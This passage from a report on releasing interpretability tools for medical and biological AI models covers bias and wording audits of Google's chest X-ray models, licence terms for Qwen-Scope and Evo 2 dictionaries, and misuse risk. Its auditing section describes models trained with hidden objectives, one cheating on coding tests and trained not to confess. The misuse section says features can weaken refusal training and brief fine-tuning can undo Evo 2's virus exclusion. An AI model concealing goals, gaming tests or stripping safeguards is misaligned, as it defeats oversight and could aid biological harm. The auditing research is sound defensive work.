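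The download rule has no separate category for trained models, so the EDPB's test for anonymity will probably decide whether a dictionary can leave the secure environment. Activations from individual patients' reports would normally have to stay. A probe fitted to many patients could leave if the researcher provided convincing tests, while a dictionary would need evidence from membership tests.

A user might rely on *EDPS v SRB* to argue that a file of coded embeddings is not personal data in the user's hands. That argument would be weak if the user also planned to publish the file, since the court looks at what later recipients could do. It would be stronger for a transfer to a single laboratory with no matching records. Access bodies in different countries could reach different answers.

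Researchers have time to develop better tests before these dates. A laboratory that wants to take a dictionary for a radiology model out of a European secure environment in 2029 could start by measuring membership leakage on open datasets, where mistakes would expose much less. Researchers have two more years for DNA models, but the problem is harder because a patient's relatives share much of the same DNA.

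## What outside auditors learned from embeddings and dictionaries

Restrictions on activations and dictionaries keep out people who want to check a model as well as attackers. Researchers often justify releases by arguing that outsiders can then find faults the developer missed. Audits of two Google models for chest X-rays show how far this is true. One team had only embeddings, while the other had the model's weights and a dictionary.

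### A bias audit with embeddings alone

Glocker, Jones and colleagues looked for bias in the first version of CXR Foundation, the model behind Google's MIMIC embeddings (*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, 2023). They had only the embeddings returned by Google's online service, not the model's weights.

The auditors used 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from CheXpert, a public dataset, and had records of the patients' sex and race. For comparison, they used an ordinary neural network they had trained on CheXpert in earlier work.

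They began by checking whether the embeddings differed between groups of patients. A standard technique, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. In a model trained to detect disease, the first few directions mainly separate sick patients from healthy ones. The researchers sampled 1,000 Asian, 1,000 Black and 1,000 White patients and compared groups along each direction with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

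$$D = \max_x \lvert F_A(x) - F_B(x) \rvert$$

Here $F_A(x)$ is the share of group A with a value of $x$ or less. The researchers compared groups along the three directions most related to disease, with one comparison by sex and three by race for each direction. They found significant differences in 10 of the 12 comparisons for CXR Foundation and in 4 of the 12 for the comparison network.

Such differences do not necessarily harm anyone. To find out whether they did, Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers of increasing complexity on the embeddings and measured how well each worked for each group. They set every classifier's threshold so that it raised a false alarm for 20% of patients without the condition, and scored it by

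$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

For pleural effusion, $J$ was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For recognizing X-rays with no finding, it was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of effusions on average with a 20% false-alarm rate, so that $J$ is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If $J$ were 11% lower, or about 0.53, the classifier would detect 73% of effusions at the same false-alarm rate. The researchers resampled the test patients to even out age, race and how common each disease was, so these factors should not explain the gaps.

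The comparison network had smaller gaps and better overall scores. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because training on CheXpert had adjusted all of that network's weights, whereas the three classifiers had to use Google's embeddings as they were. The researchers could not retrain CXR Foundation to find out, and they knew too little about its training data to trace the cause. One possible cause was the mix of patients, since more than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India.

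They concluded that such models need to be "fully accessible and transparent". Their audit supports the narrower claim that embeddings are enough to detect a gap between groups but not to find its source or test a repair inside the model. An auditor with the weights of the newer version could try the retraining that was impossible in 2023.

The audit needed both Google's service and demographic records. A researcher could repeat it with the MIMIC embeddings because they link to patients' records. If a hospital removed those links and all demographic details before publishing embeddings, it would protect patients better but make this kind of audit impossible.

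### Asking the same question in different words

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, audited several models that answer questions about chest X-rays, including Google's MedGemma. They took 26,850 questions about X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam and had GPT-4 reword them. A second language model kept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. That left 92,856 rewordings. A third model rechecked 500 of these judgments and agreed with 458.

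A model "flips" if it changes its answer when the question is reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan reported flip rates on MIMIC-CXR from 3% to 37% across nine models, although they list ten. A version of MedGemma-4B that they had retrained had the 3% rate. Among the models tested as released, MedGemma-4B had the lowest rate, at 6.7%.

The choice of what to count greatly affects these rates. In another part of the study, MedGemma-4B changed its answer for 4.8% of individual rewordings, but for 15.6% of questions it changed its answer to at least one rewording. If each rewording had an independent chance $r$ of causing a flip, the chance of at least one flip among $k$ rewordings would be

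$$1 - (1 - r)^k$$

If flips were independent, a per-rewording flip rate of $r = 0.048$ would give an 18% chance of at least one flip in four rewordings. The measured rate was 15%, which suggests that flips cluster on certain questions. The chance of a flip rises with the number of rewordings, so a comparison between models is meaningful only if each gets the same number.

A low flip rate can also be misleading. On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger MedGemma-27B flipped about half as often as MedGemma-4B (9.4% against 18.2%). But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, MedGemma-27B still gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Some of its consistency may come from relying less on the X-ray. Anyone who can query the models could run this test without weights or a dictionary.

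### Tracing flips to one feature

To look for a cause, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 cases in which rewording a question clearly flipped MedGemma-4B's answer. They recorded the model's activations at layer 17 of 34 for both versions of each question, then used a dictionary of 16,384 features to see which features had changed. Feature 3818 often changed greatly.

In a companion paper, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, work through one case in detail. They measure the model's leaning by a margin, which is positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no":

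| | Margin | Feature 3818 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there pleural effusion?" | 8.75 | 0 |
| "Is pleural fluid present?" | −0.625 | 268 |
| The rewording, with the feature's change removed | 2.0 | – |

The share of the lost margin that returned is

$$\frac{2.0 - (-0.625)}{8.75 - (-0.625)} = \frac{2.625}{9.375} = 28\%$$

Removing the changes in ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average. Recovering 28% was enough to restore the "yes" because the reworded question had produced only a weak "no".

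Across all 158 cases, removing the change in Feature 3818 recovered 45% of the margin on average, though less than a quarter in 43 cases. It fully reversed 23 flips (15%). On questions where the model had been consistent, the same operation barely changed the margin. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to many flips, but most flips persisted without it.

The researchers then set the feature to zero for every question. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of questions with a flip fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, a relative reduction of 31%, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. The trade could be a bad one if the new errors were missed cases of pneumothorax, but Sadanandan and Behzadan did not measure how false positives and false negatives changed. Removing a similarly strong feature unrelated to flips made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the model.

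The feature's meaning is less clear. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan describe it as a response to formal wording and report values of 0 to 50 for casual questions such as "Does this show X?" In the companion paper, they report 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and reject the formality explanation. They propose instead that the feature distinguishes questions about whether a finding is present from questions about ruling it out. That does not explain their own example either, because both pleural effusion questions ask about presence.

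An auditor can change a model's behaviour through a feature without knowing what the feature represents. This weakens the objection that most features lack a clear meaning. In MAIRA-2's dictionary, for example, only 1.8% of features had high-scoring labels. But an auditor who wants to warn doctors about risky wording needs the feature's correct meaning, and two papers by the same researchers give different ones.

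### A dictionary from the general model

The dictionary belongs to Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google trained on its general-purpose models, not on MedGemma. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan mistakenly write that both the dictionary and MedGemma are based on Gemma 2. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes MedGemma as a collection of Gemma 3 variants, and *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google's page for the dictionary files that the researchers used, names Gemma 3 4B as the source.

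The names probably caused the confusion, since the "2" in Gemma Scope 2 refers to the second release of the dictionaries, not to the model version. Sadanandan and Behzadan also cite the paper on the first release, which did cover Gemma 2. The mistake does not affect their results, because a Gemma 2 dictionary would not have fitted MedGemma-4B. MedGemma-4B has activations of 2,560 numbers, a size that no Gemma 2 model shares.

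In the companion paper, the Gemma 3 dictionary fit MedGemma well, reproducing 99.7% of the variation in its activations on both medical and general prompts. But if a few large entries account for most of the variation in an activation, a dictionary can score well by reproducing those and still miss smaller changes that Google's medical training introduced. Sadanandan and Behzadan's SAIL Lab later trained its medical transcoders partly to retest its explanation of the flips without borrowed features.

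The borrowed dictionaries contain nothing learned from MedGemma's patients, so data holders do not face the privacy questions that MAIRA-2's dictionary raises. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes training the dictionaries on general text and on conversations with chatbots, and Google released them under a licence that permits commercial use with credit. Auditors of other medical models built on open general models could try the same approach before asking for an artifact made from patient data. It would not work for a model such as UNI2-h, which has no general-purpose parent with a published dictionary.

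Training dictionaries for every layer of several models takes far more resources than training probes, as McDougall and colleagues point out, so few university laboratories could have made this collection. But auditors cannot count on developers to keep supplying dictionaries. The Google DeepMind team behind the collection says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has made fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

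### What the dictionary added

The table lists what each finding required.

| Finding | What the auditors used |
|---|---|
| Classifiers built on CXR Foundation do worse for women and Black patients | Embeddings, with patients' sex and race |
| Models change their answers when the wording changes | Questions and answers |
| MedGemma-27B often gives the same answer without the X-ray | Questions and answers |
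| A fixed question template reduces MedGemma-4B's flips by 21% | Questions and answers |
| Removing Feature 3818 reduces them by 31% | Weights and a dictionary |
| Retraining layers 15 to 19 reduces them by 37% or 70%, depending on the test | Weights, and questions with known answers |

Behavioural tests first revealed that the model's answers flipped when a question was reworded. Using software to rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" reduced these flips without changing the model. The reduction was two thirds of that achieved by removing the dictionary feature, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points instead of 1.3. The template should make all versions of a question identical, so the remaining flips probably come from questions in which the software failed to recognize the finding.

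The dictionary still helped, because using the template and also removing Feature 3818 reduced flips further, to 9.2% of questions. With the feature removed, MedGemma-4B's answers also depended slightly more on the X-ray. They changed 32.4% of the time when the researchers swapped in another patient's image, up from 30.8%. If the repair had made the model more consistent by making it ignore images, its answers would have changed less often after a swap.

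Retraining produced the largest reductions, but the dictionary was a poor guide to where to retrain. Because Feature 3818 is at layer 17, Sadanandan and Behzadan first retrained layers 15 to 19, which brought the margins for differently worded questions 80% closer together. Retraining layers 0 to 10 brought them 86% closer. They suggest that sensitivity to wording is better prevented in the early layers, even though it becomes visible in later ones.

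The audit required no special permission. According to the *MedGemma model card*, Google processes access requests immediately once users accept its health terms. The audit would have been much harder with a model whose developer approves each user and can refuse critics.

### Auditors with and without access to the inside

Neither medical audit had a control group, so they cannot show whether a second team without internal access would have found the same faults. Researchers have run that comparison on language models with deliberately planted faults.

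*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Anthropic researchers in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the other three also had its weights and training data. Those three may have succeeded more because of the data than because of any study of activations. Four teams are also too few to measure the difference reliably.

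Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as encouraging users to become emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

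| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have the model continue raw text from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have the model write the user's next message, with similar help | 53.2% |
| Chat, and steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts by chatting and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features pointed towards AI policy. But two tools that needed no internal access succeeded 15 times. In another case, the active features concerned programming competitions, a strong clue that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent still failed to work this out.

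The poor results may be partly due to the agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that often used its tools badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve. The best external tools also need more access than an ordinary chat window provides. An auditor must control the exact prompt to have a model continue raw text, which a company can allow without handing over weights.

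*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When the other model was keeping a word secret, the trained model answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. It matched or beat the best external method on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) goes further and turns an activation into a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the other, $R$, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

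$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

so it rewards descriptions that preserve the information in the activation. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors took on the hidden-objective exercise again, this time without the training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is the clearest evidence that reading activations can help an auditor, though the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

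The descriptions that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce sometimes contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they usually get the theme right but the specifics wrong, for example by naming a particular king when the text only mentioned his dynasty. In a radiology audit, a description might mention an effusion that is not on the X-ray, and the auditor would have to determine whether the medical model or the NLA had made it up. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that long training can make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

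NLAs would be harder to release for a restricted medical model than dictionaries are. One half of an NLA is an altered copy of the whole model, and the other is an altered copy of its first layers. For MedGemma, both would be modifications, which Google's health terms clearly treat as model derivatives. An NLA could also put the contents of a patient's report back into words, so anyone with both the NLA and a file of activations could use it to recover private details.

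The planted behaviours in these experiments also differ from the faults that medical auditors usually look for. Glocker and colleagues knew which groups they wanted to compare, and Sadanandan and Behzadan knew they wanted to test wording. When auditors have a specific question and suitable test data, behavioural tests are hard to improve on. Internal access should matter more when auditors don't know what to look for or when a model behaves differently when tested.

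### Who gets access under European rules

The EU's AI Act gives access to general-purpose AI models to authorities and the experts they appoint, but not to outside researchers in general. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and can request access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check a developer's compliance with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

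The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, provides more for outside evaluators. It is voluntary, and Google and Microsoft have signed it. For the most powerful models, signatories must normally arrange testing by qualified independent evaluators. Evaluation teams should get adequate access, which can include activations where appropriate. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

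After release, these companies must also give some independent evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against those who follow the agreed rules. They can provide access online, at their offices, on their own hardware or by publishing the weights.

These commitments apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Google trained Gemma 3 4B, the model under MedGemma-4B, on about four trillion tokens:

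$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{23}$$

That is about a hundredth of the threshold, and the additional medical training is very unlikely to have made up the difference. The Commission can designate smaller models, but unless it designates MedGemma-4B, the code's provisions on outside evaluators do not help anyone audit it.

If a company builds a model into a high-risk medical device, other parts of the Act, as adopted in 2024, let the organization that certifies the device examine the trained model and its parameters, but only if other reasonable ways of checking it have failed. The Commission has since proposed delaying and simplifying these rules. Either way, university teams like the two that audited Google's models would gain no access under them and would still depend on what the developer chooses to offer.

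### Hosted analysis as an alternative to release

A developer who wants to keep a model's weights private could run the analysis for auditors instead. Neuronpedia, a public website for examining the internals of AI models, already hosts tools for this kind of analysis on general-purpose models. Its page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstrates safety-relevant features and circuits in Gemma 3, and the site also hosts NLAs for several open models.

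Google's original CXR Foundation service, a basic form of hosted analysis, was enough for Glocker and colleagues to find gaps between groups. To repeat the work on Feature 3818, an auditor would need a service that accepts an X-ray and a question, returns the answer, its margin and the active features, and can remove a chosen feature. Such a service would overcome the objection that a dictionary is of little use without the model, because the host would run both.

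The computing would be affordable. PSF-Med's main experiments took 74 hours on a high-end graphics processor, including six hours for recording activations and removing features. Removing Feature 3818 added about 12 milliseconds to each answer.

Protecting patients' data would be harder, because auditors would have to send X-rays to the host. To meet PhysioNet's rules for MIMIC data, a host could promise to delete everything, or install the service inside the secure environment where the auditors work. The service would also need to limit what it returns, to make the model harder to imitate. An answer, a margin and a short list of active features would help an imitator much less than complete activations would.

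The host would also see every test and could change the model between an auditor's visits or withdraw access after an unwelcome result. An independent organization, such as a data repository, could reduce these risks by running a fixed copy of the model and keeping the auditors' questions from the developer.

A service could even allow some retraining. Sadanandan and Behzadan retrained MedGemma-4B on 500 pairs of questions by adding about 4.4 million trainable parameters, roughly 0.1% of the model's size. A host could run such jobs on an auditor's examples and return only the test results. If such a service had existed in 2023, Glocker and colleagues could have tested whether retraining CXR Foundation narrowed the gaps they had found, without receiving its weights.

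## Misuse and the terms set for the Qwen-Scope and Evo 2 dictionaries

An auditor who can repair a model's behaviour through its features could also use them to make the model worse. People can even use features to weaken the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. But they need the model for this, and anyone who has its weights can already retrain it. The risk that a publisher adds by releasing a dictionary is therefore a difference:

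$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{weights and dictionary}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{weights alone})$$

Suppose 30% of attempts to misuse a model succeed with the weights alone, and 32% succeed with both the weights and a dictionary. The dictionary has then added 2 percentage points, and the other 30 come from the release of the weights.

Alibaba has tried to limit misuse of its Qwen-Scope dictionaries through terms of use. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, instead limited what its DNA model Evo 2 could learn, and a dictionary for that model came out with almost no terms.

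### The prohibition in Qwen-Scope

Alibaba released Qwen-Scope in spring 2026 for its open Qwen language models. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, describe 14 sets of dictionaries for seven models, with one dictionary for every layer. The card that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published for one of the largest sets lists 131,072 features at each of 48 layers, for activations of 2,048 numbers. Counting encoders and decoders, that makes

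$$2 \times 131{,}072 \times 2{,}048 \times 48 \approx 25.8 \text{ billion weights,}$$

nearly as many as the 30-billion-parameter model they describe.

In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud promotes the dictionaries for controlling a model's output, sorting data and improving training, and mentions no limits on use. The card lists the limits under the heading "Caution". Qwen prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also prohibits using them to "fabricate, generate, and disseminate harmful information", which it describes as content that offends against public morality or "socialist core values", such as pornography or incitement. Violators automatically lose their authorization, and the "project owner" keeps the right of final interpretation.

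Deng and colleagues repeat these terms in their paper, after acknowledging that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse.

### What counts as interference or research

Suppose a company builds an English-language assistant for clinic staff on a Qwen model. The assistant sometimes slips into Chinese, so the company suppresses the feature responsible. Deng and colleagues present this repair as a use for Qwen-Scope. But the company is not doing scientific research, and it has reduced the model's ability to write Chinese.

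If "interfere" covers any change to what a model can do, Qwen has prohibited a use that Alibaba advertises. The word more likely covers only harmful changes. In that case, the terms don't conflict with the advertising, and the research exception protects people who deliberately damage a model to study it.

The Qwen-Scope terms do not define scientific research. A university experiment clearly qualifies, but work by a journalist, or by a consultant whom a hospital pays to test whether its chatbot can give unsafe advice, may not. By reserving the right of final interpretation, Alibaba claims the power to decide whether a critic of its own model is a researcher. A court might not accept this, because China's Civil Code resolves ambiguous standard terms against the party that supplied them.

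It is also unclear whether the research exception extends to harmful text. Researchers who test a model for toxic output have to generate some. The words "and disseminate" help them, because a team that keeps the text inside its laboratory has not disseminated it.

### How the prohibition fits the licence

The card identifies the licence only as "qwen". This is probably Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which lets people use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially. Companies whose products have more than 100 million monthly users must ask for a separate licence, and people who use the material to build and release another AI model must credit Qwen. The agreement does not prohibit interfering with capabilities or producing harmful content.

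Alibaba Cloud can end the agreement if a user breaches its terms, and the user must then delete the material. The prohibition is not one of those terms, so Alibaba would have to argue that the card adds a condition to the licence. Its case is stronger than Microsoft's would be for the research-only statement beside its MIT-licensed MAIRA-2 dictionaries, because Qwen's text includes a prohibition and a penalty, while Microsoft's only describes a purpose. Alibaba would still have to show that the user had a fair chance to read the prohibition.

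The prohibition also lacks a flow-down clause. Anyone who redistributes the dictionaries must include a copy of the licence, but the licence does not require them to include the caution. A second recipient could therefore receive the licence's broad permission without seeing the prohibition.

The dictionaries have stricter terms than some of the models they describe, the opposite of the arrangement for MAIRA-2. Qwen3 is under Apache 2.0, according to the licence file for a model that OpenDatalab (2025) derived from it. Someone who broke the prohibition might lose the right to use the dictionary but could still use and alter Qwen3. Alibaba has kept Apache 2.0 for a newer 27-billion-parameter model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

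### Who is bound, and how Alibaba would notice a breach

Alibaba Cloud treats anyone who uses or distributes the licensed material as having accepted the agreement. A copy of Qwen's page for one of the smaller sets shows no form to accept before downloading and lists 168 downloads in a month.

Some users may never open that page, because Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists dictionaries that its software library can load directly, and Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* (2026) lets visitors browse features online. Alibaba would find it hard to show that these people had agreed to the prohibition.

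A breach would be even harder to notice, because people run the dictionaries on their own computers and Alibaba has no record of what they do with them. If harmful text from a Qwen model appeared online, nothing in it would show whether someone had used a dictionary rather than an ordinary prompt or retraining. Alibaba is most likely to hear about researchers and companies that describe their work openly, and they are rarely the people it needs to worry about.

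A determined violator could also switch to another dictionary. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours to make, including collecting the activations, and is licensed under Apache 2.0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a larger independent collection of dictionaries for Qwen3, trained on public text instead of Alibaba's private data.

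The prohibition may still deter a company with lawyers, and it gives a hosting site a reason to remove an abusive tool, but it can do little to stop someone acting in secret.

### What Evo 2 left out and what its dictionary contains

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2 on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and many other organisms (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They included phages (viruses that infect bacteria) but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

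Evo 2's developers then checked that the exclusion had worked. The model was poor at predicting the DNA of the excluded viruses, and its probabilities did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations on proteins from human viruses. According to Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, the sequences the model generated for proteins from dangerous viruses were "effectively random". The institute adds that future models will need further safety work.

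Brixi and colleagues released the weights, code and training data under an open-source licence. By March 2026, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone.

The interpretability company Goodfire built the Evo 2 dictionary with the Arc Institute. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes training it on activations from layer 26 of the smaller, 32-layer version of the model. Half of the data came from eukaryotes and half from prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms).

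The features Goodfire describes represent basic biology. Some are active on the parts of DNA that code for proteins, or at the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches. Others track the shapes that parts of a protein fold into. One is active on prophages, which are phage genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. None of these features represents a disease or a dangerous trait.

The text of the dictionary's card, *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, contains no licence terms, limits on use or biosecurity warning. As with SAIL Lab's transcoders, the missing licence leaves careful researchers unsure what they may do but will not deter anyone who intends harm.

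### How well the exclusion holds

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with Evo 2's weights could undo the exclusion, and found that in some cases it was easy. After brief additional training on related viruses, the model predicted the DNA of an unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind in its original training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* puts the time needed at less than an hour on one graphics processor.

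The improvement carried over much less to more distant relatives. In one family of viruses, longer training reduced the model's uncertainty about an unseen group by about 20%, but the model was still more uncertain than on harmless DNA. In another family, longer training brought no significant improvement. Predicting a virus's DNA also falls far short of designing a virus that works.

Wei and colleagues also fitted probes to the activations. They measured how well different methods predicted both the effects of mutations in human viruses and how deadly strains of one virus were to mice. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. The Llama figures below are calculated from the percentage differences they report.

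| Method | Correlation with effects of mutations | Correlation with deadliness in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's own probabilities | 0.03 | – |
| The same, after additional training | 0.16 | – |
| Probe on the unmodified Evo 2 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no DNA training | About 0.10 | About 0.26 |

The probe did about five times as well as the model's own probabilities, although the test sets differed slightly. This explains why Brixi and colleagues found no useful signal in the model's probabilities while Wei and colleagues found some in its activations. Leaving out the viruses did not remove all the relevant information, perhaps because much of what a model learns about proteins in other organisms also applies to viruses.

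The signal is weak, however. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how mutations rank. Llama's activations reached almost two thirds of that correlation without any DNA training, so part of the result probably reflects simple patterns in the sequences. The 0.46 is the best result from any layer, so it is somewhat inflated. Wei and colleagues call the correlations for mutations modest and write that the model's current abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes".

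### Whether a dictionary could restore what is missing

A dictionary computes its code $f$ from the activation $h$, so the code cannot contain more information than the activation about any property $Y$ of a virus:

$$I(Y; f) \le I(Y; h)$$

Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the exclusion completely removed some knowledge from the model, reading the model's activations through a dictionary will not bring it back, though additional training can because it adds new data. Goodfire trained the dictionary on genomes of eukaryotes and prokaryotes, so the dictionary is also unlikely to have learned much about the missing viruses from its own training data.

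Where some knowledge remains, as the probes suggest, a dictionary might make it easier to find. A researcher needs examples with known answers to fit a probe, but can use a labeled feature without them. Ready-made features can be less accurate, though. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested Goodfire's prophage feature on new genomes. The feature worked cleanly on some genomes and produced noise on others, with an average score of 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on Evo 2 for the task scored 0.680.

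Steering needs separate consideration because it changes what the model generates. Goodfire reports early signs that steering could help design protein structures, but describes it as considerably more complex than steering a language model. It also points out that nobody can give Evo 2 instructions in words, so steering could add more control than it does in a chatbot. However, steering can only draw on patterns that the weights already produce, and Evo 2 has few reliable patterns for human viruses.

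On current evidence, the Goodfire dictionary is a much less promising way to undo the exclusion than additional training, which the open weights already allow. No published study seems to have tested the dictionary for this purpose, and better steering methods could make it more promising.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release can point out that withholding a dictionary does not stop others from making one. Outsiders have made dictionaries for both Evo 2 and Qwen. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* describes sparse autoencoders that another team trained on Evo 2 activations, in 31 configurations, to help separate real changes in people's genomes from errors.

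Releases also help defenders. Deng and colleagues turned a handful of Qwen-Scope features into a detector that flags a text as toxic if any of them is active. Its F1 score on English text was above 0.90, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text. The same features worked less well in languages more distant from English, such as Arabic and Amharic. The researchers also wrote safety training examples aimed at features that the existing examples had missed. The model trained on them reached a safety score of 77.75%, compared with 72% when trained on the same number of synthetic examples written without that guidance.

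*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) says that Google released its first collection of dictionaries partly because training them is expensive.

These arguments conflict. If dictionaries are cheap to train, outsiders hardly need the release, but if they are expensive, the release saves attackers money too. The best reply is that defenders may need many more dictionaries than attackers do. An attacker may need only one useful feature in one layer, which a few hours of training might supply, while an auditor who does not know where a fault lies may need every layer of several models. Withholding a large collection would then hurt defenders more than attackers.

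### The case for restriction

People who favour restriction can answer that, after training a dictionary, someone still has to find out what its features mean, and that labels reduce the skill and searching this takes. Alibaba's files contain only weights, but Neuronpedia lets users search feature explanations, so another organization can supply the labels that a cautious publisher leaves out.

Steering may also favour attackers, because an attacker who only wants unreliable output can accept side effects that would be unacceptable to someone trying to improve the model. Deng and colleagues tried to use steering to produce better answers for training, but gave up because it could not produce correct reasoning and made the text less fluent. They had more success using it to create examples of what to avoid, by making a model repeat itself endlessly, and concluded that "undesirable behaviors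 are easier to induce than correct ones". Steering MAIRA-2 also often introduced unintended errors.

*The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) argues for governing biological models before others can obtain or copy them, and for evaluating what these models could do with additional data. The same logic applies to testing a dictionary before release, because its publisher cannot recall it afterwards.

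A publisher can also share an artifact selectively. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses probes defensively, to look for warning signs in DNA from mixed samples. Its authors keep the code and data private because of possible misuse and share them on request after a review.

| Artifact | Terms for the model | Terms for the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope dictionaries | Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 | Alibaba's own licence, with a prohibition on the card |
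| Evo 2 dictionary | Open-source licence | None in the card's text |
| Evo 2 screening probes | Open-source licence | Access on request, after a review |

Unlike Qwen's prohibition, a review controls who receives the probes. But anyone with suitable labeled DNA could fit similar probes to Evo 2, so the review mostly protects the team's data and expertise. Restricting a dictionary would matter more if outsiders could not get the model's weights, because they could not make a dictionary themselves. The dictionary would then be useful mainly to someone who had stolen the weights or obtained them through a leak.

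### The evidence that would decide the argument

The most direct evidence would come from a randomized trial in which every participant gets the same model and a safe stand-in for a harmful task. Some would also get an unlabeled dictionary, and others a labeled one. If the labels accounted for most of the added success, a publisher could release the weights and hold back the most sensitive labels. The trial should also include a defensive task, because a release that helps attackers slightly could still be worthwhile if it helps defenders greatly.

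The size of such a trial depends on how small a difference matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent attempts. Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes about 90 attempts per group, but detecting a rise from 30% to 32% takes about 8,400. A modest trial could therefore rule out a large added risk, though not a small one.

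AI agents could make larger trials affordable. In AuditBench, which tests auditing tools on models with planted faults, an agent made 896 attempts with each set of tools, although repeated attempts on the same model are not fully independent. Sparse autoencoders gave auditors little benefit in that test. This is only weak evidence that they would give attackers little benefit, because an attacker, unlike an auditor, already knows what behaviour to look for.

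To test misuse of Evo 2 without dangerous material, a laboratory could train a small DNA model on data that excludes one harmless group of phages. It could then compare how much of the missing ability people recover with probes, with a dictionary and with additional training. Neither this kind of experiment nor a misuse trial of Qwen-Scope appears to have been published.

A team that found a large effect would have to decide how much to publish, because a full account could serve as instructions. The team could report the size of the effect openly and share the details only with reviewers and the model's developer.

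## Who is liable when a released probe ends up in a medical product

Most people who download an artifact mean no harm, but a product they build with it can still injure a patient. The patient may then have claims against several organizations, some of which have contracts meant to make another organization pay.

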